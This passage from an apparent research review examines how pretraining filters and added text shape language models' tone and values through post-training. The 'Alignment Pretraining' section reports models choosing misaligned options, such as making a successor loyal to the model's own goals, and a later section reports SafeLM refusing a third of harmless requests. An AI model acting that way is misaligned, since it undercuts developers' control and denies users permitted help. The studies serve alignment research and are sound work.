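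Labelling moral framing at this scale would be harder than labelling topic. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compares language models' labels with those of human annotators on three collections of text from 2016 to 2022, and notes that such collections come mostly from Western, English-speaking populations. A model that labels them well might mislabel an appeal to family honour or religious duty from elsewhere, which would make a filter's effect on such text hard to see. Researchers would need annotators from several cultures to label a sample of the pages that a filter keeps and drops.

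## How much of the effect survives in the finished model

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so a change in the tone or values of the pretraining text reaches them only if the base model learns it and post-training does not remove it. No published experiment seems to have tracked a quality filter's effect on tone through both pretraining and post-training. The available evidence comes from experiments that changed other features of the text, such as its vocabulary or its descriptions of AI.

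### A mixture of voices

A base model trained on diaries, manuals and forum posts does not write in an average of the three styles. It can continue each kind of text in its own style, and the prompt affects which style it uses. If v is a voice, c the prompt and y the continuation, an ideal model's predictions are

p(y | c) = Σ P(v | c) p(y | c, v),

where the sum runs over all voices. P(v | c) is the weight of a voice given the prompt. It is proportional to P(v) × p(c | v), the voice's share of the training text times the chance that text in that voice would contain the prompt.

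Suppose that diaries make up 10% of the text and a filter cuts their share to 1%. The weight of the diary voice then depends on how typical of diaries the prompt is:

| Prompt | How much likelier in a diary than elsewhere | Diary voice, unfiltered | Diary voice, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The river flooded in January." | Equally likely | 10% | 1% |
| "I couldn't sleep again." | 20 times | 69% | 17% |
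| A full page of somebody's diary | 10,000 times | 99.9% | 99% |

The filter again has the least effect after a long prompt with a strong voice. After a single suggestive sentence, the unfiltered model usually writes in the diary voice, but the filtered one usually doesn't.

The table assumes that both models write diaries equally well. A model trained on a tenth as many diaries may write them worse, and the model trained on FineWeb-Edu did predict tweets much worse than the one trained on FineWeb. A filter can therefore change both a model's default voice and how well it writes in rarer voices.

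Some voices may also need more training text than others. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model and had them write as a character with some trait and as its opposite. The difference between the average activations gave a direction for the trait, and adding it to the model's activations made the writing show more of that trait. Such directions first worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The one for malice was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked even at the end. The researchers suggest that traits emerge earlier if they are common in the training text and simple to express. If so, making a voice rarer could delay or weaken it, but the study compared different traits and did not test the effect of filters.

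Describing a person in the prompt may not be enough to make a model write in that person's voice. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Telling a model a participant's age, gender, nationality and similar details changed its predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations on average, and sometimes made them worse. This was true of both base models and assistants. The responses were mostly choices rather than writing, so a description might affect tone more.

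### Models pick up the vocabulary of their training text

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, by Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), is a direct test of whether models reproduce the text that developers give them, at least at the level of single words. It compares the words in a training corpus with the words in a benchmark using *unigram cross-entropy*:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

Q(w) is word w's share of the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of the training corpus. Suppose a benchmark consists of "river" and "flood" in equal numbers. If "river" is one word in 1,024 of the corpus and "flood" is one in 4,096, they count for 10 and 12 bits, and the cross-entropy is the average, 11 bits. It falls if the benchmark's words appear more often in the corpus.

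Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They also trained the smallest size on OpenWebText, which has too little text for the larger ones. Models generally scored higher on a benchmark when their training corpus had lower cross-entropy on it. For the largest models, ranking the three corpora by cross-entropy matched their ranking by score on all eight benchmarks the paper shows. FineWeb-Edu was best on science questions, while C4 beat both newer datasets on HellaSwag and PIQA. These results suggest that strict educational filtering lowers scores on those two tests because it removes their vocabulary.

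The corpora differ in much more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues next varied only the selection of documents. They ranked DCLM's documents by how much each one raised or lowered the cross-entropy on seven benchmarks, then kept the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens of each selection. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of cross-entropy removed, and the relation was almost a straight line (a correlation of −0.997 over the five selections). Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. The gain was smaller with FineWeb-Edu, about 8 points per bit, and most of it came from dropping the worst 20%.

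Most of the gain seems not to come from test questions in the selected documents. When Kim and colleagues removed DCLM documents that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, selected again and retrained, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained.

This is good evidence that selecting documents for their words changes the probabilities a base model gives to answers containing those words. A filter that removes words for grief would probably make the model less likely to write them. The result is weak evidence about attitudes, because unigram cross-entropy ignores word order. For example, "The mayor is right and the council is wrong" and "The council is right and the mayor is wrong" have identical word counts. The measure also failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar and arithmetic. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives post-training.

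### What models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* measures something closer to attitudes, including in the finished model. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only what the text said about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and repeated other documents to replace them. For other models, they left the text unfiltered and added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faced a tempting but harmful option and either took it or refused. The added text was about 1% of the total when spread throughout training.

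They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often models chose the harmful ("misaligned") option in scenarios that matched the added documents. They told the model in every prompt that it was an AI.

| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
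|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Harmful AI added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Harmful AI added at the end | 74% | 48% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 14% |

Post-training used about 2.15 million example conversations and 260,000 to 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on filtered text scored 14 points better than the one trained on unfiltered text before post-training and 10 points better after it, so about 70% of the effect survived. About 80% of the effect of adding text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining survived. These shares depend on the prompt. Without a statement in the prompt that the model was an AI assistant, the filtered model's advantage after post-training was only 4 points. The researchers trained one model on each mix, so some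 of the differences could be chance.

Post-training can also reverse an effect. The model trained on text about harmful AI throughout training was 6 points worse than the unfiltered one as a base model and 14 points better after post-training. The researchers suggest that the bad examples gave post-training a clearer target. Li and colleagues found the same reversal for toxicity in their 4chan experiment. With 10% of its text from 4chan, the base model scored 50 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41 for the model trained on clean text. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 27 and 39. Measuring only base models could therefore give a wrong idea of a filter's effect on the assistant, including whether it helps or harms.

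The effect on broader personality traits lasted less well. The researchers gave the models a multiple-choice test of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and of three dark traits, such as narcissism. Among base models, training on text about well-behaved AI lowered the scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly affected the Big Five. Post-training removed most of the differences. The lasting effect was therefore on choices that the added text described in detail. Traits closer to everyday tone changed little even before post-training.

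Adding text probably did more than filtering because it gave the models an example to follow. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in difficult situations, so it had little basis for predicting what an AI would do. On the personality test, its answers were closer to random guessing. The well-behaved AI in the synthetic documents often considers the harmful option and explains why it refuses. The documents closely resembled the test, which must have helped, but misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% even on questions the researchers had written no documents for. When they instead added fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, results were much worse, perhaps because so much of a story is about other things.

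These results don't transfer directly to quality filters. The blocklist selected by topic, and the questions were about that topic, whereas a quality filter makes many small changes across all subjects. Every model in the experiment was also trained on DCLM, so the experiment didn't vary the quality filter.

### Post-training has a slant of its own

Post-training arguably erases a filter's effect on tone. Developers train the assistant's manner directly, using examples that nearly all have the same polite, helpful voice, and this replaces whatever tone the base model had by default.

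In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) observed this happen to models' opinions. They took base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points during post-training. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

Training on example answers changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. WildChat contains real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with roughly the full increase reached after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca is a synthetic dataset in which 67% of relevant answers are supportive. Training on it made the same model 15 points more likely to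 give a supportive answer and hardly more likely to give a neutral one. Developers mostly choose such datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on opinions is unintended, as it might be with a pretraining filter.

Training on preferences between answers then changed little. In two popular preference datasets, the better and worse answers mostly differed in style and took similar positions. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that took opposite sides, one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), changed the models' opinions a great deal. Preference training can thus change opinions, but ordinary preference data contains few pairs that would do so. It affects style more, as with the annotators who preferred answers without hedges.

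*Value Drifts* shows that post-training can override a base model's starting position, but Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining text. Post-training might bring two base models trained on differently filtered text to the same position, or it might make both more neutral while leaving some difference between them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different training stages suppress different traits. Training on example answers weakened only the direction for rudeness, and DPO then weakened those for malice and flattery. None of the directions disappeared, and those taken from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant, so it could still show these traits even though it seldom did.

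Newer post-training may also take models further from the human behaviour they learned in pretraining than older post-training did. Binz and colleagues found that, in almost every comparison, base models predicted people's responses better than the assistants made from them. For instruction-trained models, the average difference was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

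### Where a difference can persist

Training with rewards usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

π_new(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of one against the other by exp(β × the difference in reward), whatever those odds were at the start.

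Suppose one model hedges in 50% of its answers and another, trained on more strictly filtered text, in 25%. If training both with the same reward divides their odds of hedging by 20, they then hedge in 4.8% and 1.6% of answers. The ratio between their odds is still three, but the gap has shrunk from 25 points to about 3, and few users would notice it. If the reward doesn't depend on hedging, the whole 25-point gap remains.

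This suggests that both sides are partly right. Post-training should hide differences in traits that developers strongly reward or punish, such as politeness, and leave differences in traits they ignore. That prediction fits the finding that some of a pretraining mixture's effect on confidence remained after instruction training. The strong correlation between models' political stances and their training data can't settle the question, because the datasets all lean the same way.

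The formula assumes that both models receive the same rewards, but pretraining can influence the rewards too, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The underlying Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any post-training.

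To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama assistants on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. It nearly closed with about 100,000 or more comparisons from another dataset. A similar gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Gemma or Llama did not close even with that much data. Two reward models by other developers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

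This is the best evidence that values from pretraining can last, and it shows one way they can spread from a reward model to the assistants that developers train with it. But Gemma and Llama differ in far more than their filters, so the experiment shows that the choice of base model matters without showing which part of its pretraining is responsible. One-word answers also differ greatly from ordinary conversation.

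### Labelling text instead of dropping it

A developer who worries about what a filter removes can keep the text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes a method called conditional training. A program scores each sentence or line, then puts a "good" marker before those that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns from both. When someone uses the model, the software running it starts the text with the "good" marker and blocks the model from producing either marker. The paper reports that building preferences into pretraining this way worked better than adding them afterwards.

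The marker is a very strong prompt. Low-scoring voices stay in the model's mixture, but they get little weight when the marker is present. If a developer labels whole documents, those marked "good" are exactly the ones that a filter with the same threshold would keep. An ideal model that always starts from the "good" marker therefore has the same default tone as one trained only on the filtered text. Labels preserve the model's ability to recognise and write in other voices, but they do not correct a bias in the score.

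Li and colleagues compared their 4chan models with two labelling methods. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each piece of text, and the other adds a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." On prompts about minority groups, the model without labels had a toxicity score of 41, compared with 22 for numerical labels and 19 for sentences. On more general prompts the improvement was slight, from 31 to 28 with numerical labels and 30 with sentences. The labelled models also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, perhaps because ordinary text has no labels.

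### Rewriting and adding text

Rewriting can remove abuse from a page while keeping its information, but it also replaces the writer's tone with the rewriting model's, as happened to the tea review.

The effect of rewriting on finished models is hard to isolate. SafeLM, a 2025 model family, combined rewriting with filtering, labels for harmful text, and added examples of refusals and moral education. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own models. SafeLM resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than their models of similar size, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for theirs. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17% of harmless requests but resisted attacks less well. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore came from its own post-training.

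Minder and colleagues added short comments to about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset. In each comment, an imaginary assistant reflects on the document in the first person, guided by a written list of values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training text. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with comments throughout pretraining, with comments only in its last stage, and with none. Another model had no comments and did not learn from any harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens.

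After identical post-training, the researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments did not target. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model with none. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models without comments ranked learning and creativity highest. Filtering out harmful text had not changed which values ranked highest. This is one of the few studies that directly compare how a filter and added text affect a finished model's values, although it tested a harm filter rather than a popularity or quality filter.

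The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the example answers in post-training were written in the same reflective voice as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same questions, it largely disappeared. A model can thus retain a value from pretraining that doesn't affect the assistant, because nothing has connected that value to the assistant's voice. The same may be true of a warm or tentative tone.

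The two projects that added text got different results on timing. Minder and colleagues found that adding comments only in the last stage had no effect on the dilemma results, although it did make the model resist attacks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents about well-behaved AI in the final 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The added texts, the tests and the post-training all differed, so it is not clear why the results did. If adding text late works, developers can use it on an existing base model without repeating pretraining.

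The form of the added text also matters. When Minder and colleagues replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or document summaries in smaller models, most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. If this holds for tone, a developer who wants an assistant to write well about grief should add first-person accounts of it rather than encyclopedia articles about bereavement, which would probably do much less, and then use some of the same first-person voice in post-training.
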